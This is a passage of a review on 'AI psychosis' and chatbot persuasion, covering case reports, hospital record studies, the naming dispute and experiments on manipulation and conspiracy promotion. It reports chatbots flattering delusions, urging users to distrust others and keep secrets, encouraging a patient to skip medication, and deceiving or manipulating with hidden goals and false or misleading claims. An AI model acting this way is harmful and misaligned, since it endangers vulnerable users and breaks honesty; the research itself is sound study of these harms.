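Ms A and the man who took mushrooms each brought the central idea to the chatbot. She asked about an AI version of her brother before ChatGPT mentioned digital resurrection. He asked whether he had created a parallel universe, and ChatGPT toned this down, agreeing only in the sense that "reality feels upgraded". But it then said he might be "at the frontier of human consciousness". Like Carla's questions, theirs conveyed a view, and the chatbot mostly agreed with it.

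In the 13-year-old's case, the chatbot may have introduced the delusional idea. She asked about past lives and ancestral practices, and according to Aquilina the chatbot's replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. It also told her, falsely, that a boy or girl she liked returned her feelings. Aquilina summarises the messages without quoting them, so we can't check whether the girl had hinted at the powers first. For the Danish student, the published excerpts are too short to show who first proposed the Herd. Who raised the idea first matters because introducing a delusion is a different fault in a chatbot from failing to challenge one the user already has.

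In all three detailed cases, ChatGPT also gave the patient a reason to discount other people, without being asked. It told Ms A that she wasn't crazy, told the second man that outsiders lacked the context to understand him, and urged the student to keep secrets. This may matter more than who thought of the delusion, because those other people might have offered contrary evidence.

A chatbot can also do harm by interfering with treatment. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who thought that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. He had hardly improved after six weeks on an antipsychotic. A support worker discovered that he was spending hours a day with a chatbot he called Noah. When he worried about the drug, the chatbot agreed that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses. His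 doctors switched him to long-acting injections and helped him cut down on the chatbot, without arguing about whether it was right. His delusions weakened over about three months. Because the two changes were made together, their effects can't be separated. But missed doses are a well-understood reason for a drug to fail, so the chatbot's contribution is easier to believe here than in most of the other cases.

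Without a transcript, a doctor may not be able to tell whether the chatbot encouraged a delusion. Caldwell and Ho (2025), in *Machine Madness*, report on a 41-year-old man who used cannabis and anabolic steroids and had previously had a drug-induced psychosis. He was working longer and longer hours with AI on what he called "quantum research", hardly slept, and called the police from a hotel because he felt unseen forces were targeting him over this work. He declined admission and left the next day. Caldwell and Ho think AI probably made him worse by keeping him from sleeping, which could have happened even if every answer he got was sensible and correct.

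### Four roles for a chatbot

These patients' cases differ widely, and one objection to the term "AI psychosis" is that it hides those differences. The computer scientist Matthew Flathers, the patient adviser Spencer Roux and the Harvard psychiatrist John Torous proposed sorting such cases by which of four roles the chatbot played. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) then used those roles to classify 28 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville.

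| Role | What the chatbot does | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | Sets off new symptoms in a previously healthy person | 3 |
| Amplifier | Worsens existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas | 18 |
| Co-author | Develops a harmful story with the user over many exchanges | 0 |
| Object | Becomes the focus of the delusion | 6 |
| None of these | | 1 |

Torous gives examples of the roles in the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026). The chatbot is the object when someone who is developing schizophrenia starts to think it has supernatural powers, and taking it away probably wouldn't stop the illness. It is an amplifier when someone has been managing a mental illness well until a make-believe romance with the chatbot keeps them up every night. His example of a co-author is the chatbot that encouraged a British teenager who broke into Windsor Castle in 2021 intending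 to kill the Queen. He thinks true catalysts are very rare and very hard to prove.

The roles describe different things. "Catalyst" is a claim about what caused the illness, while "object" only describes what the delusion is about, so a chatbot could easily be both. In Ms A's case, ChatGPT could fit all four roles. She had her first psychosis during heavy use, had several conditions that made her vulnerable, built up the story of her brother with ChatGPT over a night, and believed that ChatGPT was testing her. A rater who had to choose one role would lose most of this information. It might be better to record separately whether symptoms came before the chatbot use, whether the chatbot endorsed the delusion, and whether the delusion was about the chatbot.

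Raters also need to see the conversation to recognise a co-author, since the role depends on how a story develops over many messages. Bergson and colleagues had only clinicians' notes, and they may have counted no co-authors because the notes lacked the detail. Some of the 18 amplifiers might have looked like co-authors in a chat log.

### The search at Vanderbilt

*AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that Vanderbilt clinicians began the study after noticing more patients with delusions about AI. Torous had expected a surge of such patients at his Boston clinic but says it never came. Such impressions depend on which patients a clinician happens to see, which is a good reason to search the records systematically.

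Bergson and colleagues started with 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at the centre. They searched notes from December 2022 to April 2026 for words related to AI and kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. Two of the researchers read the remaining notes and discarded accidental matches, which left 73 people. They judged that chatbot use had worsened psychosis in 28 of these, the group they call "AI psychosis". Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use. The other 17 had used AI in neutral ways, such as looking for recipes.

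The 28 are 0.013% of the 215,712 patients. This isn't the risk of becoming psychotic from a chatbot, because nobody knows how many of the patients used one. It also isn't the share of psychotic patients whom chatbots made worse, because most of the patients presumably had other problems, such as anxiety or depression. Bergson and colleagues say the figure converges with OpenAI's 0.07% for ChatGPT users, but OpenAI's figure is about five times as high and covers a different population, so the resemblance means little.

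The division between the two groups of 28 depended on what clinicians had written down. If a patient said that an AI was controlling her thoughts and the clinician didn't ask whether she used ChatGPT, she would have been placed in the group without documented use, even if she had been talking to it every night. Some patients whose psychosis a chatbot had worsened would not have been among the 73 because their notes didn't mention AI.

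In the study, 17 of the 28 patients in the "AI psychosis" group (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of patients with neutral use and 29% of those with delusions about AI but no documented use. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in the early phase of psychosis may be especially vulnerable to chatbots. That is plausible, but clinicians may also ask more questions during a first episode because they are looking for a cause. With a long-term patient, they may mention ChatGPT only in passing, for an everyday use such as finding a recipe. The comparison with neutral users is also weak because there were only 17 of them, three in a first episode.

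A first psychotic episode doesn't imply that someone was healthy before. Of the 28 patients, 25 had a history of taking psychiatric medication. Only 11 of the 28 weren't in a first episode, so at least 14 of the 17 who were had such a history. Some may have started the medication during that episode, but 16 of the 28 had also been in a psychiatric hospital before, and by the same arithmetic at least five of these were in their first psychotic episode. This helps explain why there were 17 first episodes but only three catalysts.

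The researchers agreed on 83% of the roles before a third colleague resolved the disagreements. That figure is less impressive because one role is so common that two people assigning roles at random, in the proportions in the table, would agree about 47% of the time. The rating system has not been clinically validated, and all the raters came from the hospital under study. Raters from elsewhere, or raters with chat logs, might classify the same patients differently.

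Timing is another weak clue. Clinicians documented 24 of the 28 cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and Bergson and colleagues point out that this model was known for sycophancy. The months after the release made up about 57% of the study period, so a constant rate would have put about 16 cases there. But chatbots became more popular throughout the study period, and clinicians became more likely to mention them. Clinicians also named ChatGPT in only 15 cases. In a preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, the team concluded that AI had most often exacerbated an existing condition. In the published version, they wrote only that it "may amplify" symptoms, which fits this evidence better.

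### 38 patients in Denmark

Østergaard's group had already run a similar search in the Central Denmark Region, whose psychiatric services cover about 1.4 million people. The researchers searched more than 10 million entries in the notes of 53,974 patients, from September 2022 to June 2025, for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings generated with ChatGPT. The search found 126 patients, and two researchers read the notes independently and discussed any disagreements.

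The researchers found possible harm in 38 patients. Delusions were the main problem in 11 of them, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six, and eating disorders in five. Mania and several other problems affected fewer than five patients each. The researchers looked for signs that a chatbot had potentially contributed to symptoms, including cases where it was merely the object of a delusion, so the count doesn't establish that a chatbot made all 11 patients with delusions worse. They also found 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example to understand their diagnosis or feel less lonely.

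The Danish rate for delusions alone is about 20 per 100,000 patients, compared with 13 at Vanderbilt. The similarity gives some confidence in the order of magnitude of what clinicians record. But the rates are a poor guide to how often the problem occurs, because neither hospital system routinely asked patients about chatbots. Østergaard says in Aarhus University's *New research* that his study shows only the tip of the iceberg. He also attributes part of the rise in such notes to greater awareness among staff. Both may be true, and together they make any trend in the records hard to interpret, because the number of notes could rise while the number of affected patients stayed the same.

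The Danish student's case shows how much a keyword search can miss. He told the emergency department that some of his ideas had developed in conversations with ChatGPT. A search could have found that statement if a clinician wrote it down, but the raters would not have learned from his notes about the Herd or the encouragement he got. His doctors learned of these only because he came forward months later.

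### Early illness can drive heavy use

Even perfect notes wouldn't show whether the illness or the heavy chatbot use came first. In UCSF Magazine, Karthik Sarma, who co-wrote the report on Ms A, compares heavy chatbot use to the many showers that one patient with bipolar disorder takes when becoming manic. Early psychosis in particular might drive people to chatbots. Julia Sheffield, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, told Psychiatric News that people whose experiences are becoming strange are "hungry for answers", and a chatbot will provide them at any hour. She also thinks the answers can make the psychosis worse. If she is right, illness and heavy use feed each other, and a record that mentions both can't show how much each contributed.

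The Danish student uploaded 200 pages of his diary about a month before his family noticed a change, which counts slightly against the idea that obvious mania drove him to the chatbot. But mania can build up slowly, and uploading the diary might itself have been an early sign. A smartwatch showed that he generally slept about eight hours a night, so lost sleep is a less likely explanation for him than for Ms A.

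A comparison group would help more. Suppose 30% of people in a first psychotic episode had used a chatbot for hours a day in the month before their symptoms began. This would be evidence that chatbots contribute to psychosis only if the figure were lower among healthy people of the same age. Neither record study includes healthy users, or psychotic patients whose notes don't mention AI. Case reports have no comparison group, and psychiatrists are unlikely to write up a patient whose chatbot told them to see a doctor.

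Sarma and colleagues are inviting patients at their university's clinics to share their chat logs, and will compare the logs with what they know of the patients' mental health. This could show whether a patient's messages changed before or after the chatbot began to endorse a delusion. However, most people who talked to a chatbot for months and stayed well don't attend psychiatric clinics. To include them, researchers would have to recruit users before anyone became ill. They would need a great many, because at the rate in Vanderbilt's records they could expect to find about one case among 10,000 people.

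## The dispute over the name "AI psychosis"

Psychiatrists who agree about what happened to a patient may still disagree about what to call it. Ms A's doctors used the term "AI-associated psychosis", the Vanderbilt researchers used "AI psychosis", and others have used "AI-induced psychosis". Each term implies something about what is wrong with the person and what the chatbot did. Critics of the popular term, "AI psychosis", think it lumps different problems together, exaggerates how new they are, assumes a cause and stigmatises users.

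### Too many different cases

A name for an illness is most useful when the people it covers share a cause or need similar treatment. Nielsen and Osler argue that "AI psychosis" guarantees neither. Their main example is the definition that *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) adopted, which covers any "onset or exacerbation of adverse psychological/psychiatric symptoms" after intense or prolonged use of generative AI and doesn't mention losing contact with reality. Someone with an anxiety disorder who worried more and slept worse after weeks of talking to a chatbot would qualify, even if she knew her worries were excessive.

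Sarma told UCSF Magazine about a colleague's patient who describes the same ache or pain to ChatGPT 20 times a day. Each time, it reasonably tells her that the pain sounds normal and explains which symptoms would need a doctor. The repetition could make her anxiety worse, but calling her psychotic would be a mistake.

Au Yeung and colleagues partly concede the point. They suggest that "LLM-induced psychological destabilisation" (an LLM is a large language model) may be more precise, but keep "AI psychosis" for simplicity. Their definition was also much broader than their experiment, which would have worked just as well with a definition limited to delusions. They scripted 16 conversations in which a user develops grandiose, romantic or referential delusions (someone with a referential delusion, like Ana, sees personal messages in ordinary events), and scored how far eight models confirmed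 the delusions.

*Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) uses the label in roughly this narrower way, for delusional beliefs that appear or intensify during sustained use of AI. It notes that published accounts mention hallucinations and disordered thought far less often than delusions. The narrower definition excludes the anxious patient, but it makes "psychosis" an odd word to use when "delusions" would do.

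Even the narrower label covers several illnesses. Nielsen and Osler point out that people with schizophrenia, delusional disorder or Alzheimer's disease may all be convinced that the neighbours are spying on them, yet they may need different treatment. The same applies to a conviction about a chatbot. Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, list four conditions that the reported cases probably include:

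- a psychotic illness for which AI merely supplies the theme
- a psychosis that stress connected with AI sets off in a vulnerable person
- an overvalued idea that a sycophantic chatbot reinforces
- a mood disorder, such as mania, with delusions about AI

They accept that existing reports can't reliably tell these apart.

One could reply that "psychosis" is also a broad word, and doctors use it every day before they know whether a patient has schizophrenia, mania or a reaction to a drug. A broad name does little harm while the doctor is still looking for the diagnosis, but it could do a lot if the doctor stops looking. Torous has a related worry about research, telling the Harvard Gazette that any case involving AI now gets the label, which obscures the cases of people whose psychosis a chatbot may have caused.

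### Air looms, webcams and chatbots

People had delusions about machines long before chatbots. In 1810 John Haslam published an account of James Tilly Matthews, who believed a mechanical "air loom" was influencing him. Its tortures, according to the book's title, included "lobster-cracking" and "lengthening the brain". In 1885 the psychiatrist Victor Kandinsky described a patient who felt tormented by "currentors", people who put disturbing images into his head with a special machine. In the early 2000s psychiatrists discussed whether the experience of being a webcam was a new form of psychosis. Thomas Stompe and colleagues answered such claims in 2003 with the phrase "old wine in new bottles".

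Nielsen and Osler argue that a delusion takes its content from the surrounding culture while its form stays much the same. People believed they were on a divine mission, or that a stranger secretly loved them, before chatbots existed. If only the content has changed, there is no new disorder to name. Carlbring and Andersson reach the same conclusion from cases of patients who thought radio or television was sending them messages.

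But the air loom never answered Matthews, because it didn't exist, and television broadcasts the same programme to everyone. Torous says he can convincingly tell a patient that the television isn't talking to them, whereas a chatbot "really does talk to you". Carlbring and Andersson accept that this may change the risk. Dupré (2026), in *New Paper Proposes What Really Causes AI Psychosis*, describes a paper by psychiatrists in London and Germany that goes further. They suggest that a chatbot can help to construct a delusion because it copies the user's way of speaking, makes its replies highly personal and avoids contradicting them. Copying matters because people tend to feel close to someone who talks as they do.

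This reply shows that a chatbot may be a new influence on delusions, but not that the resulting illness is new. Lead poisoning from a new brand of paint is still lead poisoning, although doctors would want to know about the paint. An existing diagnosis, a manic episode with psychotic symptoms, fitted the Danish student well. ChatGPT's part in his case is a reason to record chatbot use alongside that diagnosis, not to create a new one.

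### "Induced" and the missing wave of patients

Sarma dislikes "AI psychosis" because it implies that AI directly causes the psychosis, a claim that "AI-induced psychosis" makes explicit. Nielsen and Osler compare the latter term to "job loss psychosis", as if losing a job were enough to explain why someone became ill. They add that even in substance-induced psychosis, an accepted diagnosis, the drug seems to act together with a predisposition. But this also supports using "induced", since a doctor who diagnoses substance-induced psychosis needn't think the drug would have affected everyone the same way. The word could be fair for chatbots too if the evidence were as good as it is for drugs, but case reports and record searches without comparison groups are much weaker evidence.

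Tong and colleagues say they use "induced" "phenomenologically rather than causally", to describe how the cases look. But they also prefer "AI-induced psychosis" to "AI psychosis" for its "greater etiological precision", meaning precision about causes. A term can't be more precise about causes while making no claim about them, and most readers will take "induced" to mean "caused".

Nielsen and Osler also point out that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots. If chatbots could cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well, there should be many more patients than there are. They conclude that chatbots probably aggravate existing problems instead. Torous expected a wave of patients at his clinic, but it never came, which supports the claim that patients are few. He says his field generally agrees that people aren't coming to hospital saying "AI caused this".

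Other clinicians have had a different impression. Those at Vanderbilt thought they were seeing more delusions about AI. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) reports that two of the team have met patients in British clinics whose emerging psychosis or mania seemed linked to a chatbot. Hospital staff may also miss the connection, as they did with the Danish student.

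The bigger weakness is the assumption that a real effect would produce a visible wave. Suppose, for illustration, that 25 people in every 100,000 normally have a first psychotic episode each year, that 1% of the population uses chatbots very heavily, and that heavy use makes an episode five times as likely. The 1,000 heavy users in every 100,000 people would then have about 1.25 episodes a year instead of 0.25, raising the total from 25 to 26. A clinic that used to see 100 such patients a year would see 104, and nobody would notice. Yet among 800 million users, roughly the number that OpenAI's estimates imply for ChatGPT, there would be 8,000 extra episodes a year. The lack of a visible wave is therefore good evidence that ordinary use doesn't often make healthy people psychotic, but weak evidence against a large effect on a small group.

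OpenAI's estimate of 560,000 users with possible signs of psychosis or mania includes people who were already ill, so it doesn't by itself show a wave of new cases. The estimate also comes from an automated analysis that, as Shah and Morrin note, may be inaccurate.

In *Delusions by design?*, Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) conclude that current evidence indicates reinforcement of delusions rather than new cases of schizophrenia. That does not rule out shorter illnesses. Nielsen and Osler suggest that many people in the news reports may have had acute and transient psychotic disorder, in which delusions begin suddenly and clear up within days or weeks. They acknowledge that this is only a hypothesis, because nobody has examined most of these people. But if it is right, some of them would have recovered before any clinic saw them, and a count of new schizophrenia cases would miss everyone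 who had the disorder.

### Stigma and ordinary attachments

Nielsen and Osler worry that such a vague label will be applied to people who fall in love with a chatbot or grieve when an update changes its personality, and to people who pick up strange beliefs from it but still share their friends' and colleagues' basic sense of reality. Companies design chatbots to invite trust and affection, so attachment is a predictable response, and nobody thinks a viewer who mourns a film character is ill. People who fear being called psychotic may also hide what is happening from the relatives and doctors best placed to help.

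The film comparison doesn't cover users who sincerely believe that the chatbot is conscious and loves them, because a film viewer knows that the character is fictional. Even so, that belief alone needn't mean illness. Sarma's group is developing a questionnaire about problematic chatbot use, which asks whether people prefer the chatbot to family and friends, believe it over human experts, or think it has real feelings. Sarma says that none of these is necessarily a problem on its own, though the combination may be. A doctor could use such questions without mentioning psychosis.

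Publicity about "AI psychosis" could also make people more willing to come forward. A newspaper article about such cases prompted the Danish student to do so. A name that mentions AI may also feel less shameful, because it puts some of the blame on a product. Au Yeung and colleagues want this shift so that vulnerable users aren't solely responsible for protecting themselves. Researchers could test whether the label silences more people than it encourages. For example, they could give heavy users a leaflet about either "AI psychosis" or "upsetting experiences with chatbots" and ask whether they would talk to a doctor.

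Dropping the label would still leave a need for a way to talk about people who are in difficulty but not psychotic. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a 2026 paper on chatbot safety, mentions users who go through a "spiritual awakening" and says these episodes aren't recognised as mental illness but can be profound and destabilising.

### Why keep the name?

The same paper reports that many clinicians are seeing a worrying pattern: a minority of users drift over days or weeks towards very doubtful convictions, delusions or a suicidal crisis. Au Yeung and colleagues divide the pattern into four phases. First, the user brings everyday tasks to the chatbot and comes to trust it. Second, the user raises personal matters and looks for agreement. Third, the beliefs harden and the user withdraws from other people. Fourth, the user acts on the beliefs. The Danish student fits this sequence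 well, since he went from thesis work to his diary, then to a secret movement, and finally to the grounds of parliament. Ms A fits less well, because she was asking about her dead brother's digital remains within a couple of sleepless nights.

Doctors are more likely to ask about the pattern if it has a name, but the evidence for the pattern comes from a poor sample. Morrin and colleagues drew on about 15 cases, including some from the media, and journalists are unlikely to report on someone who stopped at the second phase. The name may therefore make the path from homework to delusion look more typical than it is.

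Nielsen and Osler criticize the term "AI psychosis" but see a political reason to keep it, because a striking term attracts attention, which puts pressure on companies that face little regulation. They think public anger helped persuade OpenAI to make GPT-5 less agreeable. They also note that OpenAI made the model friendlier again within weeks, after users complained that it was cold, so the pressure had only a limited effect.

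Public officials have used similar language. In a December 2025 letter to AI companies, which the Iowa Attorney General published, state attorneys general listed "hospitalizations for psychosis" and "delusional spirals" among the harms linked to chatbots. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in separate but coordinated cases. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. The alleged harms include encouraging paranoia and delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and failing to discourage suicide. The states also cite the models' sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent.

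OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and wanted industry-wide policies, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). Florida had sued in June, and California followed in November with its own accusation of deceptive safety claims, according to *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (Scripps News, 2026).

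The states' main charge doesn't seem to depend on whether "AI psychosis" is a real disorder. If a company called its chatbot safe while the chatbot was reinforcing users' existing delusions, that claim could be misleading even if the chatbot had never made a healthy person ill. Someone who sues claiming that ChatGPT made them psychotic has a harder task, because they have to show what caused their illness. A doctor's choice of words could matter a great deal in such a case, because a lawyer might present "AI-induced psychosis" in the medical notes as an expert opinion about the cause, even if the doctor meant it only as a description.

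### What the other names claim

Researchers have proposed several replacements, and each commits the person using it to a different claim.

| Name | What it claims | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI-induced psychosis | AI helped to bring on the psychosis | How vulnerable the person already was |
| AI-associated psychosis | The person had a psychosis, and AI was involved | Whether AI made any difference |
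| AI-associated delusions | The person had delusions, and AI was involved | Whether AI made any difference, and whether there were other symptoms |
| Technological *folie à deux* | User and chatbot strengthened the delusion between them | Who introduced it |
| Epistemic drift | The person gradually lost confidence in accepted knowledge | Whether the person is ill |
| Existential drift | The person's sense of reality gradually became more private | Whether the person has any delusion |

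"AI-associated delusions", which Morrin and colleagues use, is the safest of these for a doctor who hasn't seen the chat log. But "associated" is broad enough to cover both the Vanderbilt patients, who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use, and the Danish student, who had weeks of encouragement from a chatbot. "Chatbot-reinforced delusion" separates these cases, but it implies that the conversation strengthened or helped to maintain the delusion. Supporting that causal claim usually takes a transcript, and even a transcript can't show how strong the delusion would have been without the conversation.

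### A madness of two

The French psychiatrists Lasègue and Falret described *folie à deux*, or "madness of two", in the nineteenth century. In the classic case, a person with psychosis lives closely with someone who isn't psychotic, the pair have little contact with others, and the second person adopts the first's delusions. Later manuals called this shared psychotic disorder or induced delusional disorder, but the DSM-5 and ICD-11 no longer list it as a separate diagnosis.

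Dohnány and colleagues see a resemblance in some long chatbot conversations. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his colleagues may be plotting against him, and the chatbot treats the suspicion as reasonable. He becomes surer and tells it more. The chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, so its next reply starts from the stronger suspicion, and the cycle repeats.

To test whether such a loop could occur, the researchers ran 300 simulated conversations about a worrying event at work. One copy of the model GPT-4o-mini played a user with a set level of paranoia, and another played the chatbot. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. But the researchers had told the chatbot which of six personalities to adopt, some of which reinforced paranoia, and no human took part, so the result doesn't show that a chatbot has this effect on a person.

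Nielsen and Osler object that the analogy with *folie à deux* treats the chatbot as if it were psychotic. Lasègue and Falret distinguished the "insanity" of the first person from the mere "absurdity" of the second, and neither word fits here, because the chatbot isn't insane and the user may be seriously ill. Dohnány and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They say only that the loop resembles *folie à deux* in extreme cases, and that a chatbot's "belief" is shorthand for its ability to play a character who has beliefs. *Speaking to no one*, another 2026 paper, defends the comparison as one between relationships. It argues that a close relationship can sustain a delusion by keeping it coherent and shutting out contradiction, even if only one party believes anything.

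That defence is reasonable, but the analogy has another problem because the roles are often reversed. Ms A brought the idea about her brother to ChatGPT, so in the classic pattern she would be the first person and the chatbot the second. This matters for treatment because doctors traditionally separated the pair in the hope that the second person, whose delusion had come from outside, would recover. Taking the chatbot away from someone who brought the delusion to it is less likely to cure them, though it might still stop things getting worse. The 13-year-old girl's case may be closer to the original pattern, if the chatbot really was the first to suggest that she had supernatural powers.

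### Two kinds of drift

The last two names in the table describe a gradual change and don't require a diagnosis. Morrin and colleagues, quoted by Nielsen and Osler, define epistemic drift as a "progressive weakening of confidence in shared reality or accepted knowledge structures". A user might start to trust the chatbot over other sources, or feel that the theory they have built with it makes ordinary knowledge irrelevant.

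Losing confidence in accepted knowledge isn't always a mistake. A woman whose doctors have told her for years that her pain is imaginary might work out the correct diagnosis with a chatbot's help, and she would then have good reason to trust her doctors less. To call a loss of confidence harmful drift, one would also have to show that the person's new sources were worse than the old ones.

Nielsen and Osler think long chatbot conversations could produce existential drift, a more private sense of reality. They argue that other people normally keep a person's sense of reality in check because they see the world from their own position and sometimes resist, whereas a chatbot has no position of its own. Some users could feel a growing tension between the world they share with the chatbot and the world around them, while others could feel nothing unusual because the chatbot's company hides their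 growing isolation. Nielsen and Osler compare the drift to joining a cult or a conspiracy group, except that those groups contain other people. In their view, it becomes psychosis when the person can no longer set their own perspective aside and see how odd it looks to others.

A friend might notice the second form before the user does, perhaps because the user has stopped explaining things that others can't be expected to know.

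Ben believes something false because a chatbot made a good case for it. He trusts newspapers and his friends as much as he did before, and his sense of reality hasn't changed, so neither kind of drift describes him very well.

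## Persuasion by chatbots and how it differs

Ben's chatbot talked him into a false belief, and the broadest definitions of persuasion would also cover Carla's case. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* defines persuasion as altering someone's belief, position or opinion on a specific matter. By that definition, a calculator that corrected Carla's sums would have persuaded her, and so would a chatbot that agreed with her until she felt surer of her method.

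Neither counts as persuasion under the narrower definition, which requires the persuader to have chosen the conclusion in advance. The conclusion may be true, as when a doctor tries to convince a smoker to quit. The persuader may be the company that writes a chatbot's instructions, so the definition doesn't require the chatbot to want anything.

### Rational persuasion and manipulation

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation. They describe rational persuasion as open about its goals and reliant on relevant facts and sound reasons, which the listener is free to think over. They define manipulation as deliberately bypassing or weakening someone's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. A chatbot's intentions are hard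 to establish, so it is easier to judge manipulation by how the influence works.

The researchers asked 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India for their view on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some then read one-sided cards, while the others chatted with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy. The researchers also told the model to use manipulative techniques in half of these conversations and not to deceive anyone in the other half.

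An AI model then checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the chatbot had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only a goal.

More manipulation didn't reliably change more minds. On public policy, both versions of the chatbot did better than the cards, with no clear difference between them. On investments, the manipulative version was better at strengthening a view the participant already leaned towards, but no better at reversing one. On supplements, it reversed more preferences. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in belief, though the chatbot may have used them most on participants who were hardest to convince.

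Under Akbulut and colleagues' definition, a rational persuader is open about its goals, but both versions of the chatbot hid theirs. These results therefore don't show that honest persuasion works as well as manipulation.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that a conversation with a chatbot lowered people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the effect was still there two months later. That chatbot argued only against the theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues later tested whether a chatbot could increase belief as effectively as reduce it, in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026).

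The researchers ran three experiments with 2,724 Americans. They registered the design and most of the main analyses beforehand, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result later. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, then randomly assigned each one to a version of GPT-4o told to argue for or against the theory. After at most ten messages, the participant rated the theory again.

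| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Change in belief after arguments for | Change in belief after arguments against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.7 | −12.1 |
| Standard | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, with an instruction to use only accurate arguments | 818 | +4.8 | −11.2 |

In the first two experiments, the chatbot was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them, and OpenAI's safeguards made no clear difference. The average belief at the start of the first experiment was about 55, so a typical participant who heard the case for a theory went from unsure to leaning towards it. A few people went much further. One person went from 49% to 99% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. But very large changes were more common with the debunking chatbot, which moved 16% of people by at least 40 points,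 compared with 8% for the one promoting the theory.

Participants also rated the promoting chatbot's arguments as stronger and its manner as more collaborative. Costello and colleagues suggest this may be because people had picked theories they found partly credible, so the promoting chatbot was affirming their judgement. Some of its effect may therefore have come from agreeing with people, but agreement can't have been essential, since the chatbot that challenged people moved them just as far.

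In the third experiment, the instruction to be accurate cut the effect of the pro-conspiracy arguments by more than half and hardly changed the effect of the arguments against. In about 15% of the conversations where the chatbot was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't really do so. The researchers read 60 of these conversations and found that the chatbot often began by supporting the theory, then turned against it while setting out the facts.

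Even so, accurate claims can mislead. A chatbot could truthfully tell someone that governments have tried to change the weather and that aircraft leave trails in the sky, then let them connect the two. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. In all three experiments, the most accurate quarter of the pro-conspiracy conversations still raised belief by 8 to 13 points.

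### Reversing the new beliefs

After these ratings, the researchers told everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory that the chatbot might have misled them, and checked that they understood. A second chatbot then rebutted the first one's false claims. This lowered belief by 17.7 points in the first experiment and 14.6 points in the second, both times to below its level before the first conversation.

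This is good evidence that people whom a chatbot has just persuaded can still respond to evidence, whereas Ana kept her belief when she saw a chart of her failed predictions. However, the study's correction was unusually strong. It came within minutes, and the second chatbot could read the whole first conversation and answer it point by point. The researchers also told participants that the first chatbot had made false statements, which might have lowered belief even without the second chatbot's evidence. A friend trying to correct a belief that someone had held for a month would have none of these advantages. The researchers also didn't check whether belief was still lower weeks later.

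### Many claims, delivered quickly

Most of the other large experiments are about politics. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 people in Britain talk to one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message it had written.

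Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best of the eight strategies the researchers tried. It moved people by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for telling the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Appealing to the listener's moral values did worse than that simple instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average, which is surprising given how much people worry about personalised propaganda.

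Some of the claims were false. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to provide facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. David Rand, who helped lead the research, suspects that a chatbot runs out of true claims when it has to produce more and more of them (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*). The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive.

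*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes similar experiments run before real elections. In the United States, a conversation increased support for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump by about 2 to 3 points out of 100. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes this as larger than the average effect of political advertising. Waldron reports that voters in Canada and Poland who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved by about 10 points. A chatbot supporting the Canadian Conservative Pierre Poilievre increased the share of participants who would vote for him by 7.2 percentage points, but by only 2.5 points when it was instructed to avoid facts and evidence.

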